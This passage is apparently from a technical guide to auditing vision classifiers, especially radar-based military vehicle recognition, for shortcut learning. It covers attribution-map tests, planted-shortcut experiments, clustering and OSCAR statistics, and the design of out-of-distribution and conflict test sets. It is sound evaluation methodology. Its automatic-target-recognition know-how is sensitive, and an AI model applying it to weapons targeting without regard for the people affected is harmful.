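With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which contain the bird. For ReLU networks without bias terms, ε-LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so it has the same weakness. An auditor should compare the signed values numerically, because two maps can look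 alike even when their signs are unrelated.

Attribution maps that multiply the gradient by pixel brightness can mislead on radar images, because the vehicle is usually much brighter than the ground. Suppose the vehicle covers 10% of the image chip and is four times as bright as the ground. In a network with random weights, the gradient is about as large on the ground as on the vehicle, so multiplying by brightness gives the vehicle about (4 × 10) / (4 × 10 + 1 × 90) = 31% of the positive attribution. A 31% share may therefore reflect only the vehicle's brightness. The auditor should calculate the same share for a randomised copy of the network and consider only the difference.

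*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this test depends on the task and the data. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation gave accurate maps that differed visibly from those of a random network. The auditor should therefore run the test on the chips and the kind of network under audit, rather than rely on results from photographs. A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels.

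### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability that the network gives to its original answer. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates a better map.

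*Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval*, by Karus, Schwenker and colleagues, reports both tests on photographs of warships. Two of the four researchers list an affiliation with Hensoldt Optronics, a German maker of military sensors. The data set has 15,858 photographs of 137 classes of military vessel. A vision transformer correctly identified 99.6% of the test photographs. In one photograph of a Kulmbach-class ship, deleting the top 4% of pixels cut the probability of the right answer from 0.87 to 0.13. The averages were as follows.

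| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.035 | 0.819 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | 0.040 | 0.785 |
| Sliding window | 0.048 | 0.798 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.756 |
| Attention rollout | 0.182 | 0.674 |

The Kulmbach class differs from the Hameln class only in its radar structure, which includes a large sphere on top of the superstructure. RISE and the sliding window, which hides one square of the picture at a time, both highlighted the sphere. Grad-CAM highlighted the whole ship and some of the background. Attention rollout, which traces the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, did the same.

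RISE had some advantages in this comparison. It makes its maps by hiding pixels, as the deletion test does, so it should do well on that test. Karus and colleagues also chose its mask size by minimising the deletion score on one of the photographs. They applied Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, to a transformer, so its poor result may not carry over to the convolutional networks common in radar work. They scored only pictures that the network had classified correctly, but an auditor is at least as interested in the errors.

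As with region ablation, the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike the training images, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues warn about. The auditor can check this by deleting the same number of pixels in random order, and then in order of brightness. On a radar chip, the brightest pixels will cover most of the vehicle, so deleting the pixels that a useful map ranks highest should lower the score more than deleting the brightest ones.

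Even a perfect deletion score doesn't show that the network uses permitted cues. If a network recognised ships by the harbour behind them, an accurate map would highlight the harbour and score very well. This is a real possibility with the warship photographs, because some ships visit certain ports more often than others. Karus and colleagues selected varied pictures to weaken such links, but chose not to keep each photographer's pictures on one side of the split.

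### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The most informative test is to train a network to use a known shortcut and see whether the map reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. For a given signal and class, this is the probability that adding the signal to a picture the network had assigned to another class changes its answer to the given class. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

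They then compared maps using a similarity index. Values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
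| Tag present: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag present: spurious and normal networks | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag absent: spurious and normal networks | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture, the spurious network's maps highlighted it. The normal network's maps also highlighted it somewhat, even though that network wasn't using it, so an auditor could raise a false alarm. Without the tag, guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for both networks. The other two methods' maps differed more, but a real audit has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between two maps wouldn't identify the missing tag. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

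Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attribution maps can confirm a visible shortcut the auditor already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a different way to score those methods.

An auditor could run the same experiment on a radar classifier. The developer would train one copy of the network on chips with a bright square in the corner for a single class, another with the clutter 3 decibels brighter for that class, and a normal copy for comparison. If the auditor can't use the attribution maps to tell the copies apart, even knowing what was added, the maps won't be much use for the real classifier. The test requires the training data and the developer's cooperation, and a method that reveals the bright square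 could still miss a feature such as damp grass.

### What newer tests have found

Recent work has made the problem of false alarms look worse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. The probability that they gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

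Clark and colleagues made attribution maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of whether the network had learned to use it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. When they compared networks trained on the first two versions of the training data, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%.

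Much of the watermark's effect on the maps came from how the software encoded brightness. Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained new networks that performed equally well. The pictures were the same, but with ε-LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area instead of raising it. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, reversing the scale is the same as switching from a black baseline to a white one, which took the vehicle's share from 50% to 0% in the earlier example. A network may still react to a watermark it has never seen, or may need to detect a meaningless one in order to discount it. Attribution to the watermark would then be accurate, but it still wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut.

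Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or random masks, so their result doesn't cover every method. Grad-CAM can fail for another reason. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the training pictures of sheep, and the network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the cause of the mistake, which was the absence of the square.

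Their solution is to look at the training pictures as well. For each one, they calculate how training on it would affect the network's error on the test picture:

similarity = cos(∇*L*(training picture), ∇*L*(test picture))

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The method then produces a heat map of the training picture showing which pixels affect this similarity most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square. This approach suits military data well, because a shortcut that is missing in the field may still be present in every training chip. It requires access to both the training data and the network's gradients.

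*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports better results for a method that hides whole concepts instead of pixels. Its experiment planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, and compared the attribution to real concepts with the classifier's loss of accuracy. As the classifier relied more on the shortcut, the attribution to real concepts fell. The correlation was 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. This is encouraging, but the fall indicates only that the classifier is relying on something else. The auditor would still have to identify it, and would need results from a classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts to know that the attribution was low.

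### Shortcuts on the vehicle itself

An attribution map can be completely accurate and still fail to reveal a shortcut, because it shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a network recognises the only T-62 in its training data by a dent in the hull, the map will highlight the hull, where an auditor hopes to see the attribution. Paint and surface texture cause the same problem in photographs.

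A network's reliance on viewing angle is even harder to see in a map. A network that associates steep views with howitzers may detect a steep view from the pattern of bright corners. Those corners are on the vehicle, so the map will look the same as one from a network that recognises the howitzer's shape.

Sensor noise and overall brightness affect the whole image, so an attribution map has no correct location to highlight. Clark and colleagues tested a brightness shortcut by darkening half of their animal pictures and brightening half of their vehicle pictures. The networks learned the shortcut, and their score on the measure used for the watermarks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. The researchers measured attribution to lightness separately from hue and saturation. For most methods, attribution to lightness depended on the test picture's brightness and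 hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

To find such shortcuts, the auditor has to change the suspected property and keep everything else the same. For example, they can test the network on a different tank of the same type, add another sensor's noise to the chip, or rescale the chip's brightness. If the network's classification changes, it was using that property, even if the attribution map looked sensible.

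### How maps affect people's trust

Developers often promote heat maps as a way to build trust. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. That is useful for choosing between networks, but a military operator usually has only one and must decide whether to believe a particular answer.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an auditor's task. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw an explanation. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median rating of the spurious classifier, which participants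 should have rejected.

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps made people more cautious, which is some evidence that maps don't always increase trust. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants clearly rejected the classifier only when they had both a warning about what might be wrong and scores for named concepts, such as the spurious signal itself.

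Attribution maps are most dangerous when they look right. An operator who sees a heat map centred on a vehicle may take it as proof that the network recognised the vehicle, but the map can look much the same when the label is wrong. In Bacha and George's example, the network labelled a sheep "cow" and the map highlighted the sheep. Such a mistake is harder to spot on a radar chip, where a bright patch in the right place would make the wrong label more convincing.

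Before giving operators attribution maps, the auditor should test whether the maps help them. The auditor can show operators a mix of maps from the real classifier, a randomised copy and a copy with a planted shortcut, and ask which classifiers they would reject. If operators do no better with the maps than without them, the maps should not be in the display.

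## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

Masks and background swaps test features that people already suspect, so they can miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 everyday photographs, contained one for years. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in the corner identifying where the picture came from. One classifier learned to associate the tag with horses and scored well because the test pictures had tags too.

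An auditor can search for unlisted shortcuts by clustering attribution maps, grouping the classifier's errors, examining its internal features, or tracing its answers back to the training images. These methods produce candidates, which the auditor then has to test.

### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues first noticed the tag while comparing LRP maps from two classifiers that both did well on horses (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). A neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while an older type of classifier's maps highlighted the corner with the tag. Reading maps one by one is slow, so the researchers developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to go through a whole data set.

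SpRAy starts with an attribution map for every image of interest, such as all the horse images. The software shrinks the maps to the same small size and calculates how similar each pair is, for example as exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two maps and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. It then links the maps in a graph, with stronger links between more similar maps, and divides the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The graph's eigenvalues suggest how many groups there are. If four groups are almost separate, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

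For "horse", SpRAy found four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found that the neural network was using the plain blue padding around pictures of the sky, which the software had added to make them square, to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they read the network's maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

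*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how clearly the maps of each class separate into groups. An auditor with 50 vehicle types could use it to decide which types to examine first. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

Clustering works best when the classifier uses different cues for different images of a class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates clustering on handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. If every zero were red, the maps might form a single group and nothing would look unusual. MSTAR is more like the all-red case, because all the chips of its only BTR-70 seem to show the same patch of ground. The auditor should therefore inspect the largest group as well as the odd ones.

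Radar chips also show a vehicle from every direction, so the clustering may just group the maps by which way the vehicle faces. The auditor could cluster only chips whose vehicles face within 30 degrees of each other, but that would leave about 25 training chips for most MSTAR classes. Finally, unreliable maps produce unreliable groups. Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps highlighted a watermark even in networks that hadn't learned to use it, so clustering could separate the watermarked pictures and raise a false alarm.

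### Grouping the classifier's errors

Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, looks for groups of similar images that the classifier often gets wrong. The auditor runs labelled test images through the network and records the values in its last layer before the class scores, often hundreds of numbers per image. A clustering algorithm groups the images of each class by these numbers. The auditor then calculates each group's error rate and looks at the images in the worst groups. If most of the misidentified T-72s are in one group, and the images in it all show wet ground, then wet ground is a candidate shortcut.

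Spurious features will probably show up in such groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which 95% of the water birds are on water and 95% of the land birds are on land. In the last layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the images of each class separated by background. In a vision transformer, land birds on water were mixed in with water birds on water. ResNet-18 correctly classified 91% of the water birds on water but only 46% of those on land, so an auditor who grouped its errors would probably have found the problem.

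The search needs test images on which the shortcut fails. Shaya's network made only about three mistakes per class on the standard MSTAR test, which is too few to group. The images in a high-error group may also have several things in common. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the group doesn't show whether the errors come from one misleading cue, several, or a lack of evidence about the object itself.

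### Testing concepts and neurons

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) checks whether a human concept affects a class score. The auditor collects perhaps 100 chips that show the concept, such as wet grass, and 100 random ones. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal features, and the direction *v* at right angles to its dividing line represents the concept. For each T-72 chip, the auditor calculates

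sensitivity = ∇*S* · *v*,

where *S* is the T-72 score and the gradient is with respect to the internal features. The TCAV score is the share of T-72 chips with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of them, a small push towards "wet grass" inside the network would raise the T-72 score. The auditor repeats the calculation with other random chips to check that the result isn't chance.

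Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on their planted shortcuts. When they included the shortcuts among the concepts, TCAV revealed the hospital tag and the stripes but was less reliable for the blurred background. When they tested only the medical concepts, the scores didn't distinguish a network that used a shortcut from one that didn't. TCAV is therefore a good way to check a long list of concepts with little effort, but it won't find a concept that isn't on the list.

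An auditor can also examine individual neurons. Le and colleagues measured how far each last-layer neuron focuses on a suspected region. For neuron *i*, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each of *N* images, kept only its strongest area *b*, and calculated

*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (area of *b*ᵢⱼ inside the suspected region / total area of *b*ᵢⱼ).

They tried this on photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Some neurons scored above 0.7 and focused on the patch, others focused on the lesion, and many switched between the two from picture to picture. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%, so most of the model's dependence on the patch was probably in the neurons that switched. In vision transformers, it was hard to find a clear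 set of neurons that encoded only the patch.

This score requires a mask of the suspected feature. To search without a mask, the auditor could find the neurons that contribute most to the "T-72" score and look at the chips that activate each one most strongly. Those chips would be hard to interpret if the neuron responds to several unrelated features.

### Tracing an answer to the training images

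An auditor needs only a misclassified picture to start using Bacha and George's heat maps of training pictures, which revealed the red square beside the sheep. For one sheep that the network called a dog, the most harmful training pictures were a dalmatian and a picture of a dog and a sheep, in which the heat map highlighted the dog. If a radar classifier labelled a farm lorry beside a hedge "ZIL-131", the same procedure might lead the auditor to ZIL-131 training chips that contain a similar hedge.

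Bacha and George tested the maps by keeping only the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, training the network on the result for one more step, and measuring the loss on the related test picture. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The maps therefore identify pixels that matter to training, at least in small pictures of everyday objects.

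The results depend on the ranking method. Influence functions, an older way to rank training images, tend to rank mislabelled or unusual images highly, whichever answer the auditor is investigating. Adebayo and colleagues used influence functions and concluded that the auditor must know the shortcut in advance and choose a test image that contains it. Bacha and George had more success with a picture that lacked the red square, but they had planted the square themselves, so they knew what to look for.

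### How OSCAR compares three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a statistical test over a whole set of attribution maps. The auditor has to name an attribute and know its value for every image, so OSCAR isn't an open-ended search, but the auditor doesn't need to know what the attribute looks like. This would suit military collections, where the records may identify the flight or sensor even though nobody knows what trace it left in the images.

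OSCAR uses three networks. The test network is the one under audit. The attribute network learns to predict an attribute, such as "woodland" or "factory", from the images. The baseline network learns the same task as the test network, but from data in which that attribute is balanced across the classes.

1. Make an attribution map from each network for every image in a held-out test set.
2. Divide the maps into regions, using a regular grid, patches that follow the average edges in the images, or an atlas of named parts.
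3. Average the attribution in each region and rank the regions within each image, with 1 as the most important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one rank profile per network.
5. Calculate how strongly the profiles correlate.

Achara and colleagues define three correlations. The pairwise correlation compares the test and attribute networks directly, and its null hypothesis is that their rankings are unrelated. The partial correlation first removes from both profiles whatever the baseline's ranking can predict, and its null hypothesis is that the baseline explains all the similarity. The deviation-based correlation removes the baseline's influence from the test network's profile only, and its null hypothesis is that the test network's departures from the baseline are unrelated to the attribute network's ranking.

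The partial correlation matters most because all three networks may highlight the middle of the chip simply because the vehicle is there. With T, A and B for the test, attribute and baseline networks, it equals

ρ(TA·B) = (ρ_TA − ρ_TB ρ_AB) / √[(1 − ρ_TB²)(1 − ρ_AB²)].

Suppose the test network's profile correlates 0.6 with the attribute network's and 0.7 with the baseline's, and the attribute and baseline profiles correlate 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation between the test and attribute profiles, controlling for the baseline, is (0.6 − 0.35)/0.618, or about 0.40. If the test and attribute profiles correlated 0.35 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be zero.

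To test significance, the software shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled regions give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. It also resamples the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. A final map shows how much each region contributes to the partial correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute was gender for the faces and sex for the X-rays and brain scans. They made the attribute a strong clue to the label. For instance, all but 50 of the 10,000 training faces were blond women or men who weren't blond. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they raised the share of images that broke the pattern to 40%, the partial correlation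 fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, which is good evidence that it tracks the shortcut.

OSCAR also did better than checking whether a network encodes the attribute. A simple classifier predicted a patient's sex from the internal features of the biased X-ray network only slightly better than from those of the balanced one (0.92 against 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

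The final maps highlighted the lower face in the photographs and were spread out in the X-rays. When the researchers weakened the face network's features in the suspicious regions and strengthened the rest, accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender it classified worst rose from 21% to 75%. When they used shuffled maps instead, that accuracy stayed at 21% on average. For X-rays, one network improved from 26% to 30% and another got slightly worse.

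The significance test probably gives p-values that are too low, because shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent. With pictures of this size, Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 produces only 7 by 7 cells, which the software enlarges before dividing the map into a finer grid, so neighbouring regions have similar ranks. This hardly matters for the biased networks, whose correlations are very strong, but it could matter for a weak correlation.

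Radar classifiers present two further difficulties. OSCAR assumes that a region means roughly the same thing in every image, which is true of cropped faces but not of vehicles that point in all directions. Regions defined relative to the vehicle, such as turret, hull, shadow and rings of ground, might solve this if there were enough of them. Three regions have only six possible orders, so the shuffling test could never give a p-value below one in six. The baseline network also needs balanced data, which MSTAR can't supply for ground type if each vehicle stood in only one place.

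### Separating several shortcuts in one data set

OSCAR averages over the whole test set, so it may miss a shortcut that the network uses in only some images. A classifier might use a wall to recognise a lorry in one scene and a row of trees in another. In August 2026 Achara and colleagues published an extension that keeps each image's rankings separate. For each image, it calculates a shortcut map of the regions that support agreement with the attribute network and a task map of the regions that support agreement with the baseline.

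The software then groups the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, using either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns. Eight is a convenient number to inspect, not an estimate of how many shortcuts exist.

To test whether the groups were useful, the researchers formed them on half of the test images and calculated each group's error rate. They used these rates to rank the other half by risk and measured what share of the errors were in the riskiest 20% of images. A random 20% of images would contain 20% of the errors on average. The table compares the mixture method with a simpler one that ranks an image as riskier the less the test and baseline networks agree on it. "ViT" is a vision transformer and "ResNet" is a convolutional network.

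| Images and attribute | Groups, ViT | Groups, ResNet | Low agreement, ViT | Low agreement, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender | 63.5% | 59.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57.1% | 40.2% | 60.8% | 43.0% |
| Birds, background | 48.1% | 73.8% | 46.2% | 79.5% |
| Tissue samples, hospital | 43.4% | 46.2% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Skin lesions, data source | 40.2% | 31.5% | 44.2% | 34.5% |

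The groups beat chance everywhere, but the simpler ranking did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The groups have the advantage of showing an auditor where the suspicious regions are and which images share them. In one group of faces, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, most of which showed blond men.

The shortcut maps are only suggestions. In the bird pictures, the researchers knew that the background was the shortcut, yet covering the most suspicious eighth of each picture widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 1 to 7 points. A cue that fills the whole background may be too spread out to cover this way. A region can also score high because both networks rank it lower than expected, so a high score doesn't prove that the network used the region.

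The extension handles one known attribute at a time, and Achara and colleagues suggest first using subgroup discovery to find attributes worth testing. They tested neither OSCAR nor the extension on military images.

### From a candidate to a finding

An auditor who suspects a shortcut after examining one set of images needs a different set to confirm it. Suppose the auditor divides the test set into 200 subgroups and tests each for an unusually high error rate at the 5% significance level. Even if the classifier has no weak subgroups, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 will look significant. If the subgroups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

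Real weaknesses can get lost among the false alarms. If five of the 200 subgroups are weak and the check detects 80% of them, the auditor gets four real results and about ten false ones. The problem is worse when a search uses the classifier's errors to form the subgroups, because selecting images that the classifier got wrong inflates the error rate measured on them.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the search would then miss moderate weaknesses. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, which gives 0.025% here. If a classifier has a 5% error rate, the auditor would expect two errors in a subgroup of 40 chips. Five errors would be significant in a single check, but the corrected threshold requires nine.

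Searching with a loose threshold and confirming on fresh images is usually better. Before the search, the auditor sets aside some images, separated by vehicle, site or flight so that near-duplicates don't end up on both sides. After the search, the auditor writes each candidate as a prediction, such as "adding this bright strip beside a lorry will change at least 10% of answers to T-72", and tests it on the images set aside. With fourteen candidates, the threshold only has to be corrected for fourteen tests, which makes it 0.05/14, or about 0.36%.

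The confirming test should change the suspected feature without changing the object, as a background swap does. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both removal and addition. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A radar auditor should remove the strip from T-72 chips and add it to lorry chips, with a similar strip elsewhere in the chip as a control. If the predicted change doesn't occur, the auditor should report the candidate as unconfirmed, because the fresh set may have been too small to detect the effect.

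### When the search finds nothing

A search can fail because all the test images contain the shortcut, because the attribution maps are poor, or because the auditor looks at the right images and doesn't recognise the problem. To estimate how often searches fail, the developer can train several classifiers with planted shortcuts, like those used to check attribution maps, and mix them with normal ones. The auditor then searches them all without knowing which ones have planted shortcuts.

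If the auditor finds 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. Even if the auditor finds all 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The normal classifiers provide the false-alarm rate.

The miss rate determines how reassuring an empty search is. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an unlisted shortcut, and the search never raises a false alarm. With a 30% miss rate, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.5), or 23%. With a 90% miss rate, the chance falls only to 47%.

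The developer should plant faint features as well as obvious ones and report their miss rates separately. Radar shortcuts such as damp grass or sensor noise are probably more like Adebayo and colleagues' blurred background than their hospital tag. Even then, the measured miss rates will probably be too low, because developers can only plant kinds of shortcut they have thought of.

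## Building test sets from conditions outside the training data

A new location changes the soil, plants, buildings and weather together, so testing a classifier there can expose a shortcut that nobody thought to look for. But if the score falls, it is hard to tell why. An auditor who wants to find out has to plan the test set before anyone collects the images.

### Why a random split can't reveal a shortcut

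A test set drawn at random from a collection contains the same correlations as the rest of the collection, which is why the rule "grass means tank" could score 95% in the earlier example. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) calls this in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on images that users later collect elsewhere, is almost always lower.

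Holding out a larger random share of the same data doesn't remove the bias from sampling too narrow a range of conditions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's (2021) guidance for US defence evaluators separates this bias from chance fluctuation, which shrinks as the number of images grows. A hundred thousand image chips from one field in June give a very precise estimate of accuracy for that field in June, but not for other places or seasons.

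### Choosing what to change

An out-of-distribution test set contains images from conditions that differ in a known way from those of the training data. To build one, the auditor starts from the statement of purpose and lists the factors that could differ between the training images and images from the place of use. Liu and colleagues group these factors under target, scene and sensor. The table gives an example for each of seven factors.

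| Factor | In training | Held out for the test | How to keep the other factors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Two grassy ranges | A sandy range | Take the same vehicles there in the same season |
| Season | Summer | Winter, with snow | Use the same vehicles and parking places |
| Sensor | One aircraft's radar | Another aircraft's radar | Fly both on the same day at the same angle |
| Depression angle | 15 and 30 degrees | 45 degrees | Leave the vehicles where they are |
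| Individual vehicle | Two T-72s | A third T-72 | Park it where the others stood |
| Damage | Intact vehicles | A vehicle without its turret | Put it where an intact one stood |
| Camouflage | Bare vehicles | Vehicles under nets and branches | Image each vehicle before and after covering it |

The auditor holds out every image from one condition, such as winter. The developer then can't use any winter image to train the classifier or choose its settings.

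Changing one factor at a time lets the auditor trace a drop in performance to that factor and keeps the number of test conditions manageable. Seven factors with three levels each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but testing a familiar baseline and each one-factor change from it takes only 1 + 7 × 2 = 15 conditions. This plan misses failures that occur only when two factors change together, such as snow seen from a steep angle, so the auditor should also test the few combinations that the classifier is most likely to encounter.

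Class and background are the exception, because the auditor needs every vehicle in every place. With four vehicles and four parking places, a crew can park one vehicle in each place on the first day, then rotate them all by one place on each of the next three days. Each vehicle then appears once in each place and on every day, and the crew makes only 12 moves.

ATRNet-STAR's official splits mostly follow the one-change principle. The table shows how two of the networks Liu and colleagues tested performed on them.

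| Change between training and test | Training chips | ConvNeXt | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Scene | 19,584 | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| Depression angle (15 degrees to steeper ones) | 24,361 | 43.1% | 32.9% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 18,636 | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Polarization | 24,361 | 83.1% | 63.1% |

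HDANet also learns to outline the vehicle during training. It scored 7 points lower than ConvNeXt on the random split but 17 points higher on new scenes, so an army that chose between them using the random split would pick the network that would do worse in a new country.

The random split has about three times as many training chips as the others, which accounts for some of the drops. It can't account for most of the drop on the scene split, since ConvNeXt still scored 88.4% on a new frequency band after training on 27,711 chips. But the good results for band and polarization aren't evidence against a background shortcut, because the same vehicles stand in the same places in both halves of those splits, and a network could still classify them by recognising the ground.

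### Conflict sets

In a conflict set, the suspected spurious feature points to one class and the object belongs to another. If all the training images showed tanks on a firing range and trucks in a farmyard, the conflict set would contain tanks in the farmyard and trucks on the range. For comparison, the auditor also needs new images of the original pairings, taken on the same days as the conflict set.

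Suppose three networks each scored 95% on a random split but only 75% on a new test with equal numbers of images from the four pairings. The table gives the share of correct answers, with each network named after the cause of its errors.

| Vehicle and place | Noisy radar | Cluttered farmyard | Reliance on ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on range (familiar) | 75% | 90% | 94% |
| Truck in farmyard (familiar) | 75% | 60% | 92% |
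| Tank in farmyard (conflict) | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Truck on range (conflict) | 75% | 90% | 56% |
| **All images** | **75%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Familiar average minus conflict average** | **0** | **0** | **36 points** |

The networks differ in the last row, though not in their average score. Noise lowers every cell equally. A cluttered farmyard, where walls hide parts of the vehicles, lowers one familiar cell and one conflict cell, and the two effects cancel. Only reliance on the ground produces a gap between familiar and conflicting pairings. If "tank" and "truck" are the only labels, the gap is also the average increase in a vehicle's chance of being labeled "tank" when it moves from the farmyard to the range. That chance rises from 58% to 94% for a tank and from 8% to 44% for a truck, an increase of 36 points in both cases.

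A network that relies entirely on the spurious feature will score below chance on the conflict set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found this when it reversed an extreme correlation in medical data. Noise alone would push a two-class network towards 50%, so a score well below that is strong evidence that the network relies on the spurious feature.

A test set from new conditions can still contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. *Spawrious* points out that many benchmarks for unfamiliar conditions never reverse the correlation in their training data. One of them tests on satellite pictures taken several years after the training pictures, which leaves any link between place and label intact. If an army parks its tanks on grass at the new site too, a network that uses grass as a shortcut will pass the test.

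The gap also doesn't show which part of the farmyard affects the classifier. It could be the soil, the buildings or the angle of the light between them. Swapping patches of ground in the images can help narrow down the cause.

### Civilian vehicles, decoys and wrecks

A test set with only military vehicles can't measure how often a classifier labels civilian objects as military, so the auditor adds hard negatives. These are non-military objects that look like military ones or appear in similar surroundings, such as tractors that leave ruts in muddy fields, engineering vehicles with tracks and long booms, and ambulances built on an army lorry chassis.

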